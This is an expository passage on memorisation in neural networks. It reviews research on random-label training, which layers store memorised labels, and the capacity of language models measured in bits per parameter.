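### One way to learn, many ways to memorise

Gu and Tresp also asked whether separately trained networks end up with the same function. For each class, they searched for a picture that the first network assigns to that class as strongly as possible. To keep the pictures realistic, they searched only among those that an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 can produce. They ran the pictures through a second network and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far its probabilities were from the first network's. If the first network gives "ship" a probability of 1, this divergence equals the second network's loss with "ship" as the correct label.

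Gu and Tresp found that divergence was close to zero between networks trained on true labels, even when they differed in depth and design. It was high between networks trained on random labels, even between two copies of VGG11 that differed only in their random starting weights. They conclude that networks learn in the same way but memorize in different ways.

Agreement on the pictures that the first network rates as most typical of each class doesn't show that networks learn photographs in only one way, because networks trained on photographs are most likely to agree on those pictures. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of networks on ordinary test pictures. Two networks trained on the same real data disagreed on about as many pictures as either got wrong, so two networks with a test error of 15% would give different answers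 for about 15% of new pictures.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

The most detailed comparison is by Attri and Guth, who trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with random labels and 20 with random pixels. Each random-pixel image is pure noise but keeps the label of the photograph it replaced. The networks had three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. The 20 networks in each group had the same training set, including the same random labels, and differed only in their starting weights.

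To measure disagreement, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let pₘ be the probabilities that network m gives to the ten classes for some picture, p̄ the average of these over all 20 networks, and H the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/20)(H(p₁) + … + H(p₂₀)).

Subtracting the second term separates disagreement from uncertainty. Suppose there are two networks, and both give 50% to "frog" and 50% to "ship". Their average is also 50–50, so both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one network instead gives 100% to "frog" and the other gives 100% to "ship", the average is still 50–50, but neither network is uncertain, so the second term is zero and the disagreement is 1 bit.

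Networks trained on true labels disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test pictures. With random labels, the networks' predictions on the training pictures diverged for a time, then matched almost perfectly, as fitting the same labels required. On test pictures, the networks grew more confident but disagreed more. This gap between training and test pictures was even wider with random pixels. Attri and Guth report that a random-label network is equally likely to predict any of the ten classes for a given test picture, depending on its starting weights.

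The 20 networks don't all give the same answer for new pictures, so the training set alone doesn't determine how a memorising network labels them. This also means the networks can't all be copying the label of the most similar training picture while judging similarity in the same way. A confident prediction from one network is therefore poor evidence that it has learned a rule. Comparing its predictions with those of a second network trained from a different start would reveal any disagreement, without requiring correct labels.

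Networks trained on real photographs with random labels may still agree somewhat. Attri and Guth compared their groups of networks with 20 hypothetical networks that each pick a class independently. The random-pixel networks disagreed about as much as the hypothetical ones, and the random-label networks disagreed somewhat less. This difference is only weak evidence of a shared tendency, because the comparison assumes that all 20 networks are equally confident.

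### Presentations needed per example

The number of epochs needed to fit a training set is also the number of presentations per example. Attri and Guth measured it for five training sets of between 3,125 and 50,000 pictures. They recorded the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%, called t₉₅, and found that it follows

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n,

where n is the number of examples. The limit a is the number of presentations each example would need in an extremely large training set. It was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The other constant, b, was nearly the same for all three, between 72,000 and 78,000. Taking b as 75,000 gives the values below.

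| Training data | a | t₉₅ with 3,125 examples | t₉₅ with 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

For 3,125 random labels, b/n is 24, so the formula gives 34.7 + 24, or about 59 presentations. For 50,000 labels, b/n is 1.5, which gives about 36. Each label therefore takes almost 40% fewer presentations when there are 16 times as many to store.

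With true labels, it is expected that each picture needs fewer presentations as the training set grows, because each new frog helps the network learn the other frogs, but with random labels it is strange. In a plain table with a separate entry for each picture, training on one picture changes only that picture's entry. If each presentation closed a tenth of the gap between the entry and its label, each entry would need the same number of presentations in a table of 50,000 as in a table of 3,000. If the entries competed for limited space, the number would go up. (Space does run short: Attri and Guth estimate that 16 times as many random labels need a network about three times as wide.) The number can go down only if training on one arbitrary pair helps the network store others. Shared edges and textures can't be the whole reason, because the effect also appears with random pixels.

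Batch size also matters. In the runs above, each batch held 108 pictures regardless of training set size, so an epoch had 29 updates for the smallest set and 463 for the largest. Attri and Guth repeated the runs with batch size and learning rate both increased in proportion to the training set, which kept the number of updates per epoch at about 29. With true and random labels, the number of presentations still fell, though training took slightly longer. With random pixels, the advantage vanished for larger sets, and networks trained on a quarter or more of the data failed to fit all of it within 100 epochs.

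The cause is unknown. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b presentations, which looks like a fixed number for each example plus some 75,000 to get started, or about 700 batches of 108. Perhaps a network needs roughly that much training before it can store anything well, and this initial training then helps it learn all the examples. Attri and Guth don't test this idea, but they suggest checking whether the gradients of different examples point in similar directions.

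They also present the formula as a summary of their measurements rather than a law. It is based on one run per setting, using one image dataset and small convolutional networks, and some of the random-pixel runs were unstable.

Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend. In their MLPs with 4,096 units, the epochs needed to reach 100% training accuracy rose with the size of the training set, and rose faster when more of the pictures were noise. The two experiments differ in network design, training settings and the accuracy they required, and either result could be specific to its set-up. Measured learning times can also depend heavily on how accuracy is scored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how quickly small language-model-style networks of different sizes memorise random labels. The times it reports are two to fourteen times shorter when accuracy is scored after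 each epoch with dropout off than when it is scored during training with dropout on.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found that larger language models also needed fewer presentations of their training text. They counted how many times models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters had to see a collection of Wikipedia articles before they predicted 90% of its tokens correctly. But that 90% includes tokens that a model could predict without having memorised them.

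## Which layers learn from random labels and which store them

A network trained on random labels still receives real photographs, and its early layers adapt to what those photographs have in common. This can help the network then learn a new task faster. Researchers disagree about where the network stores the labels. Some experiments suggest the last few layers, and others suggest small groups of neurons scattered across the network.

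### What the first layer picks up

The first layer of a convolutional network processes a picture in small patches, often three pixels by three. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 27 numbers. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, so patches differ mostly in overall brightness and much less in contrasts within the patch, such as between its left and right sides.

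Statisticians call these directions principal components. The first is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together, and the eigenvalues are the variances in those directions. For patches of five by five pixels from CIFAR-10, Maennel and colleagues measured a variance of 12.3 along the first component and 1.45 along the second.

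Each neuron in the first layer has one weight for each of the 27 numbers in a patch, so the neurons form a cloud of points in the same 27-dimensional space as the patches. Before training, this cloud is equally wide in every direction. Maennel and colleagues' main theorem is that training on random labels stretches or squeezes the cloud only along the principal components of the data.

They checked this on 70 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The alignment is hard to see in the weights of any single neuron. But when they pooled the first-layer neurons of all 70 networks, the strongest principal components of the weights looked like the images' principal components, or like mixtures of two components with similar variance.

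### A proof by reflection

The proof relies on symmetry, so it doesn't need to follow what happens during training. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. Both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and x₁ varies much more than x₂, so the principal components are the two axes. Suppose also that a second training run flips the sign of every x₂.

1. The new inputs are exactly as likely as the old ones, because the bell curve is symmetric. The labels are random, so they fit the new inputs as well as they fitted the old.
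2. Give every starting weight w₂ the opposite sign too. Starting weights have no preferred direction, so these are also as likely as the originals.
3. A first-layer neuron depends on its input only through w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both factors of the second term have changed sign, so the sum is the same, and so is everything that later layers compute from it.
4. Each step of gradient descent in the second run is therefore the mirror image of the same step in the first run, and the final weights are mirror images too.

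Every outcome (w₁, w₂) is thus as likely as (w₁, −w₂). The average of w₁w₂ therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. The weights are uncorrelated, so the cloud isn't tilted and its principal components lie along the axes, like those of the data.

The first step fails with real labels, because an input with a flipped sign might belong to a different class. Maennel and colleagues still found alignment in networks trained on real labels. They suggest this happens because a patch of nine pixels is nearly independent of the whole picture's label, so real labels are almost random for the first layer.

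The theorem also assumes that inputs are normally distributed and that patches don't overlap. Photographs and ordinary convolutional layers break these assumptions, so the evidence in those cases comes from experiments. The theorem doesn't determine how wide the cloud becomes along each component. In the experiments, the width mostly increased with the variance of the data along the component, but decreased for the components with the highest variance. Maennel and colleagues suspect that high-variance components learn faster, but that training limits those with the highest variance, which keeps them from dominating the rest.

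### When pre-training on random labels helps

To test whether what a network learns from random labels is useful, Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a deeper version of VGG11, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. They then gave it a new output layer and trained it on 25,000 other pictures. Training usually enlarges the weights, which by itself can change the speed of later training, so before the second training they scaled each layer's weights back to their original overall size.

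After pre-training with five random classes, the network learned the new pictures faster than one trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. After a shorter pre-training with 50 random classes and slightly larger starting weights, it learned them more slowly. Both pre-trained networks reached lower final test accuracy on real labels than the one trained from scratch.

Several settings differed between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. But Maennel and colleagues noticed that in the slower network, neurons in the late layers had come to respond to fewer and fewer pictures. When the labels changed, many of these neurons stopped responding altogether. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every picture also has a gradient of zero, so it can't recover, and the network has to learn the new task with fewer neurons. Wider networks tolerate this loss better.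 In a smaller convolutional network, widening the last hidden layer from 64 neurons to 1,024 reduced the harm.

The speed-up seems to come largely from the alignment. In a simple network, Maennel and colleagues replaced the pre-trained first-layer weights with random ones drawn with the same covariance, and the network learned just as fast. They then built the starting weights of three convolutional layers without using random labels, from the 16 strongest principal components of each layer's inputs. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary start and 39% after pre-training on random labels. Starting from the 16 weakest components gave 15%. After 1,000 steps, however, the pre-trained network fitted 78% of its training set, compared with 68% for the constructed one.

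Maennel and colleagues repeated the comparison in about 3,000 runs with varied settings. Pre-training often sped up later training and rarely slowed it down. In one of the two sets of ImageNet runs, however, it helped only ResNet18, the one design whose weights they had not scaled back.

### Data augmentation changes the task

Maennel and colleagues left out data augmentation because it gives the network extra information. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) included it in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. They trained a ResNet18 with a small MLP on top to fit random labels, cropping, recolouring, mirroring and blending the pictures afresh at every step.

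They then looked at the output of the ResNet, below the MLP. For each test picture, they found the 20 training pictures with the most similar outputs and predicted its label by a vote among their true labels. This is an example of probing, which uses a simple classifier to find out what information can be read at some point in a network. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions.

| Training of the ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
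|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 40.6% | 16.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% | 42.7% |
| Real labels | 83.6% | 50.5% |
| Real labels with augmentation | 91.3% | 68.2% |

Anagnostidis and colleagues found that fitting random labels without data augmentation made the layers' outputs less useful than those of an untrained network, and more so in deeper layers. Probe accuracy fell only from 37% to 34% in the earliest layer they probed, but to about chance in the last layers.

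With augmentation, the ResNet learned features from random labels that were nearly as good as those from real labels. But in the layers of the MLP on top, pictures with the same random label lay close together, and a vote among neighboring pictures' true labels predicted a picture's true label no better than guessing.

Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity. Each picture has far too many altered versions to store one by one, but they all share the same random label, so the network can save space by learning to treat them as the same picture. The features this requires, which ignore cropping and colour shifts, also help to recognise frogs. Learning them took a long time, and the loss hardly moved for about 3,000 epochs before it suddenly fell.

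The useful information here comes from the people who chose the image alterations, because they knew that a cropped or mirrored frog is still a frog. The sharp split between layers that learn and layers that store the random labels may also depend on the network's architecture, since the layers that fitted the labels were an MLP that ordinary ResNets don't have.

### Rewinding the last layers

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) studied where a network stores random labels when it also learns from real ones. They shuffled half the labels of CIFAR-100 and trained VGG-16 and other networks for up to 1,000 epochs, without data augmentation or weight decay.

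At every layer, they measured how well flat boundaries could separate the classes. Their measure, manifold capacity, is

α = P/N,

where P is the number of classes and N is the number of dimensions needed before a flat boundary can usually split the classes into two arbitrary groups. If 100 classes need 1,000 dimensions, α is 0.1. Tangled classes need more dimensions and so have a lower α. With 50 pictures per class, the theoretical minimum is 2/50, or 0.04.

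For the pictures with shuffled labels, they calculated α twice, grouping the pictures first by random label and then by true class. When test accuracy was at its best, α for the random-label groups was near its minimum in every layer, and the true classes became easier to separate with depth. As in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment on MNIST, the network at first sorted many mislabelled pictures correctly. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but in the last few layers the random-label groups had abruptly become separable and the true classes had become harder to separate again.

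Stephenson and colleagues then tried to undo the memorisation by rewinding one layer to its weights from an earlier epoch while all other layers kept their final weights. Rewinding the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, but not the three fully connected layers after it, brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its best value. In ResNet18, the effect appeared in the last two layers.

Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients in early layers and found that they became small only well after the network had memorised the labels. This is evidence against the idea that early layers don't memorise because little gradient reaches them.

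This result identifies the layer whose late changes most reduced accuracy on new pictures. It doesn't show that the random labels are stored there, because test accuracy doesn't measure whether the network can still reproduce them. The network also still contained information about the true classes. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the true labels can be recovered from the layer outputs of memorising networks without changing any weights.

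### Deleting neurons at random

Another way to look for stored labels is to remove parts of the network and measure the effect. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set neurons to zero one by one in random order and tracked accuracy on the training set. In convolutional networks they removed whole channels (a channel is the set of outputs that one group of shared weights produces across the image). They tested an MLP on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and varied the share of random labels in each dataset.

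All the networks started with nearly 100% training accuracy, but those trained on random labels lost it sooner as neurons were deleted. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to every neuron. Morcos and colleagues had expected this because arbitrary labels take more space to describe than a rule. A network that memorises them should therefore use more of its capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something it depends on.

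The same pattern appeared without random labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on the real CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. In another test with 96 combinations of training settings, robustness to deletion had a correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. Researchers may therefore be able to use deletion to estimate how well a network generalises without a test set, though Morcos and colleagues tried this only on simple datasets.

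Dropout, which trains networks to work with some neurons missing, only partly removed the difference. Networks trained with 20% dropout, for example, coped with losing about 20% of their neurons whether their labels were real or random. When more were removed, the networks trained on random labels failed much faster. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can keep just enough copies of each stored item to withstand the dropout used in training.

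These experiments don't settle which layers store the labels. In the two convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues deleted channels only in the last three layers.

### A few neurons in many layers

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the belief that memorisation happens in the last layers. They gave 10% of the training pictures a wrong label and trained two ResNets and a vision transformer (an image classifier with an architecture like a language model's). Their datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

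The first test compared gradients in each layer. The mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much gradient as the other nine tenths combined, mostly in the opposite direction, and no layer stood out. This is weaker evidence that storage is spread across layers than it seems, because the two gradients nearly cancelled, and gradients that nearly cancel must be about equal in size wherever the labels are stored.

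Maini and colleagues then rewound one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training, as Stephenson and colleagues had done, but measured accuracy on the mislabelled training pictures. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on this accuracy. Before epoch 30, the networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels, yet rewinding a layer to that period often left the memorised labels intact. The layers that mattered most varied with the network and the dataset, and were much the same as those that mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

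Maini and colleagues got more direct evidence by retraining one layer at a time. They reset the layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer on only the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

Failing to recover the wrong labels proves much less, because the retrained layer may have reached a different solution. One layer of the MNIST network recovered over 70% of the wrong labels partway through retraining but less than 10% by the end.

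Finally, they looked for the neurons responsible for individual predictions in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, they searched for the channel or neuron whose removal would most increase the loss on that picture without harming performance on others. They set it to zero and repeated the search until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, the removed units were spread similarly over many layers.

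Each channel must help to store many labels. CIFAR-10 with 10% noise has 5,000 mislabelled pictures, so giving each one five channels of its own would take about 25,000 channels, far more than a ResNet-9 has. The count may also be low partly because the network predicts the wrong label by only a narrow margin. A frog labelled "truck" still has all the features of a frog, so a small disturbance could change the prediction back to "frog".

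### Choosing where the labels go

Maini and colleagues also tried to control where the network memorises, using a method called example-tied dropout. In each layer, a fixed share of the neurons is always active. Each training picture also has its own small set of extra neurons, active only when that picture is in the batch. What the network learns about many pictures can build up in the shared neurons, while a one-off label can be stored in the extra ones. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra neurons.

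| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before → after | Correct labels reproduced, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Switching off the extra neurons removed nearly all the memorised wrong labels, and test accuracy rose slightly. With ordinary dropout, a comparable network still memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

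The method also lost about 9% of the correct labels on CIFAR-10. Most of these belonged to pictures that were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. This fits Feldman's argument that networks have to memorise rare examples even when their labels are correct.

Example-tied dropout shows that training can confine memorised labels to chosen neurons. It is less informative about ordinary training, where nothing ties a picture to particular neurons.

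### Why the experiments seem to conflict

The experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes.

| Method | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probing each layer (Stephenson and colleagues) | How separable the random-label groups are | Separable only in the last few layers |
| Rewinding one layer (Stephenson and colleagues) | Test accuracy | Mostly recovers when the last convolutional layer is rewound |
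| Rewinding one layer (Maini and colleagues) | Accuracy on wrong labels | Last layers matter little, and the critical layers vary |
| Retraining one layer on correct labels (Maini and colleagues) | Accuracy on wrong labels | Most single layers are dispensable |
| Deleting random neurons (Morcos and colleagues) | Training accuracy | Falls sooner in memorising networks |
| Deleting selected neurons (Maini and colleagues) | Removals needed to change one prediction | About five, in many layers |

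To give a picture its random label, a network has to distinguish the picture from the others and then attach the label to it. The first step can be spread over many layers, but the label becomes readable only near the output. Probing detects only a readable label, so it picks out the last layers even if earlier layers did most of the computation. Deleting selected neurons can disrupt either step, so this method finds important neurons throughout the network.

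The two rewinding results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Late changes to the last convolutional layer could spoil predictions on new pictures even if other layers hold most of what the network needs to reproduce the wrong labels. Rewinding a layer also restores old weights that may no longer suit the layers around it. Retraining avoids this mismatch by letting the layer adjust to its neighbours, so the same layer can seem essential when rewound but dispensable when retrained.

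The networks also had different amounts to store. In Stephenson and colleagues' main experiment, 25,000 random labels from 100 classes held about 166,000 bits. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, 5,000 wrong labels, each from nine possible classes, held about 16,000 bits. A network with less noise to store might have room to keep the same information in several places, which would make individual layers look dispensable. Running all these tests on one network at several noise levels would show how much the amount of noise affects the results.

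Together, the results suggest that random labels become readable in late layers, but that the information behind them is spread over many layers. The retraining experiment is the best evidence for this spread, because it directly shows that the network retains the wrong labels after losing a layer.

### Reading random labels from networks trained on real ones

All these networks had to fit wrong labels, but Becker and colleagues also used their random-label heads to study networks that learn only real ones. They trained a vision transformer with 12 blocks of layers on ImageNet and gave each picture one of 100,000 random labels, so about 13 pictures shared each label. After every block, they attached a head with a single layer of weights to predict the random label. The heads' errors changed only the heads' weights, so the transformer learned only from the real labels.

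The head predicted almost none of the random labels from the first block's features. Accuracy was high in later blocks, and was about 70% with the final features. A head trained on the final features of an untrained transformer failed, so these features became useful for telling individual pictures apart only through training on real labels.

Becker and colleagues use the head's accuracy to measure how much the network memorises, but the random labels are stored in the head's weights, because the transformer was never trained on them. The transformer supplies a description of each picture that is distinctive enough for the head to attach an arbitrary label to it. The first block's output must also contain plenty of detail about individual pictures, but a single layer of weights can't use it, so near-zero accuracy there doesn't mean that the information is missing.

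Accuracy doesn't always increase with depth. In a RoBERTa language model trained to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers, accuracy peaked at layer 7 of 12 and then fell.

The measure also differs from Feldman's definition of memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the head's accuracy on a given picture was consistent between sets of training runs, but its correlation with the picture's score under Feldman's definition was only 0.08. A picture that closely resembles others of its class can be easy to classify even when it is left out of the training set, and still be distinctive enough for a network to learn a random label for it.

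### Penalising the network when the head succeeds

Becker and colleagues then kept training the head to predict the random labels, but penalised the rest of the network when the head succeeded. They propose that the head's accuracy approximates Rademacher complexity. If so, lowering that accuracy should improve generalisation.

On ImageNet, a strong penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, and lowered training accuracy. Redrawing the random labels every epoch, so that the head had nothing to learn, eliminated the gain. On CIFAR-100, the penalty also stopped the head from predicting random labels, but test accuracy fell and training accuracy stayed the same. This happened with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the difference between the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 results probably comes from the data.

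Becker and colleagues suggest that details of individual pictures are most useful when examples are scarce. ImageNet has over 1,000 training pictures per class, and CIFAR-100 has only 500. Consistent with this, the penalty stopped helping when they trained on small parts of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few pictures, penalised networks failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 pictures. Part of the harm on CIFAR-100 arises because some of its test pictures are near-copies of training pictures, so memorising the training set improves test accuracy. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, where memorising those labels could only hurt, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

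The penalty also shifted some memorisation to earlier blocks. Applying it only at the last of the 12 blocks made heads at blocks 10 to 12 less accurate on the random labels, but heads at blocks 2 to 6 more accurate. Applying it at every block lowered this accuracy everywhere but no longer improved test accuracy, and heads placed inside the last four blocks could still predict some random labels. Some memorisation remained even at the final layer, where a new head trained on the frozen features of a penalised network predicted 14.65% of the random labels, compared with 0.001% for guessing.

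## How many bits a language model stores per parameter

A network that has to store many random labels has less room for spare copies of them, so its total capacity matters. Researchers have measured capacity most carefully in language models, where estimates range from about half a bit to nearly four bits per parameter. In most studies, total capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the bits per parameter depend on the training procedure and on what the researchers counted.

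### Two random labels per weight

The oldest result is from 1965, when Thomas Cover showed that a perceptron with N inputs can fit about 2N random labels. A perceptron is a single neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum.

His proof counts labellings. Each example is a point in N dimensions, and the weights define a flat boundary through the origin, with points labelled +1 on one side and −1 on the other. For P points with no special alignment, C(P, N) is the number of labellings that some boundary can produce. He then adds one more point.

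1. Each achievable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way, because the new point falls on one side of the boundary.
2. It extends in both ways if the boundary can move across the new point without changing any old label. Some boundary with the same old labels then passes exactly through the new point.
3. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one dimension less to move in, so there are C(P, N − 1) labellings of this kind.

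Therefore C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1). A single point has two possible labels, and working up from there gives

C(P, N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ].

With two weights and four points, for example, 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings work.

The chance that a perceptron with N weights can fit random labels on P points is the number of labellings it can fit divided by 2^P, the number of possible labellings. This equals the chance that P − 1 fair coins show at most N − 1 heads. When P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 coins and the condition is that tails outnumber heads, so the chance is exactly one half. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit 1,900 random labels about 99% of the time, but 2,100 only about 1.5% of the time.

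Each binary label holds one bit, so the capacity is two bits per weight, even though the proof allows weights with unlimited decimal places. Most changes to those decimals don't alter any label. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit by calculating how the volume of weight settings that fit the labels shrinks as labels are added. Her approach also works for restricted weights, and Krauth and Mézard used it in 1989 to estimate a limit of about 0.83 labels per weight when every weight is +1 or −1.

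*Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to sequences of tokens. Each token is a list of d numbers, and the model has a d × d matrix of weights for each position. The number of random associations it can store per position grows as d², again in proportion to the number of weights. But this model is still linear. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alternates MLP layers with attention layers that pass information between tokens. No comparable formula exists for it, so researchers have to measure its capacity by experiment.

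### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers from scratch on random token strings. With N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the training set holds

N × S × log2(V) bits.

Their strings hold 704 bits each, so 10,000 of them hold 7.04 million bits.

Morris and colleagues measure how much of this information a trained model has stored by using the model to compress the strings. Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to encode a string, and a token with probability p takes −log2(p) bits. With a model that has learned nothing, a string still takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the string's 64 tokens take only 64 bits, so the other 640 must come from the model's weights.

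They then repeated the training with more and more strings. While the set is small, the model stores nearly all of it, and the total number of stored bits rises with the size of the set. Beyond a certain size the total levels off, and this maximum is the model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, enough for about 5,100 strings. If it trains on 50,000 strings instead, it can store an average of only 72 bits per string.

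The plateau rose in proportion to model size. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when the models used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when they used 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, so precision isn't the main limit at these settings.

The figures are lower bounds, since a better-trained model might store more. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters that they had first trained on Wikipedia text. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly. As a check, they compressed strings the model had never seen, and these shrank by less than a quarter of a bit each.

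### Memorisation in real text

For real text, Morris and colleagues have to subtract what general knowledge of the language would predict anyway. A reference model represents that knowledge, and the unintended memorisation of a passage x is

max(0, log2 p_model(x) − log2 p_reference(x)).

If the reference model compresses a passage to 200 bits and the trained model compresses it to 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 220 bits, the count of memorised bits is zero. The count depends on the reference model. In the first example, a better reference model that compressed the passage to 170 bits would reduce the count from 50 to 20.

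Morris and colleagues trained language models on increasing amounts of text, and the models memorised it until they reached their capacity. With still more text, unintended memorisation fell and the models generalised better.

Morris and colleagues offer an explanation of double descent based on capacity. They measure the training set in bits, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues counted training examples, and they find that test error peaks around the point where the information in the training set begins to exceed the model's capacity. They suggest that a model with spare capacity can lower its training loss by storing passages one by one, but that once its capacity is full, it can improve further only by using what the passages have in common.

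The location of the peak fits this explanation but doesn't prove that a lack of space causes generalisation. Spare capacity doesn't force a model to memorise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye trained small transformers on arithmetic, and some learned the rule straight away even though they had ample room to store every training answer. The first version of Morris and colleagues' abstract described the change as the start of grokking, which usually means that a model starts to perform well on new examples long after it has fitted its training set. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, says only that models "begin to generalize".

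### Predicting who was in the training set

Capacity also helps predict how well membership inference works, which is the task of determining whether a passage was in a model's training set. The usual test flags a passage as a member if the model's loss on it is low. Morris and colleagues score the test by F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are members with the share of members that the test flags. With equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing scores 0.5.

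The researchers fitted a curve to results from small models that predicts the score from capacity divided by the number of training passages. They then used the curve to choose training sets for two models that matched sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The table compares the predicted and observed scores. Its third column gives each model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of 64-token training passages.

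| Parameters | Training passages | Capacity per passage | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 171 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.56 billion | 77 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 19 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 |

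The predictions were good at both ends of the curve and worse in the middle, where it is steepest. Since the curve came from much smaller models, these results are decent evidence that the ratio of capacity to data matters for larger models too.

Many current models train on more than 100 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 64-token passage's share of the model's capacity is about 2.3 bits, far below the 33 bits at which the test barely beats guessing. Morris and colleagues conclude that such tests should fail on the average passage for most modern models. However, a passage that occurs many times in the training data may still be easy to identify.

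### Facts in synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with made-up facts. They invented up to 20 million people, chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and wrote the facts out in English sentences. A birth date holds about 16 bits because there are 12 × 28 × 200 possible dates. Each person's attributes total about 48 bits, and with a million people, the name adds roughly seven more.

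After training, the loss on the names and attributes indicates how many of these bits the model has not stored. GPT-2-style models of many shapes and sizes stored about two bits per parameter, so each person took up about 27 parameters. This required training on each fact about 1,000 times. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored only one bit per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li vary the wording and order of the sentences and count only the facts. A model that stored one fixed sentence about a birthday might not be able to answer a question about it, but they report that their models can. Storing facts in a usable form may be part of why their figure, 2 bits per parameter, is lower than the 3.6 for random strings. The training also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much capacity it takes to make a fact usable.

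### Why the figures differ

Song and Ye followed Morris and colleagues' method but got only 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825. Their models had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and were trained under strong regularisation, with 20% dropout and a weight decay of 1.0. Each example consisted of four random tokens and a random label containing 6.8 bits of information. Each of Morris and colleagues' strings holds about 100 times as much, so Song and Ye's models had to distinguish about 100 times as many inputs to store the same number of bits. Song and Ye measured capacity with only this training recipe, so it's unclear which difference matters most.

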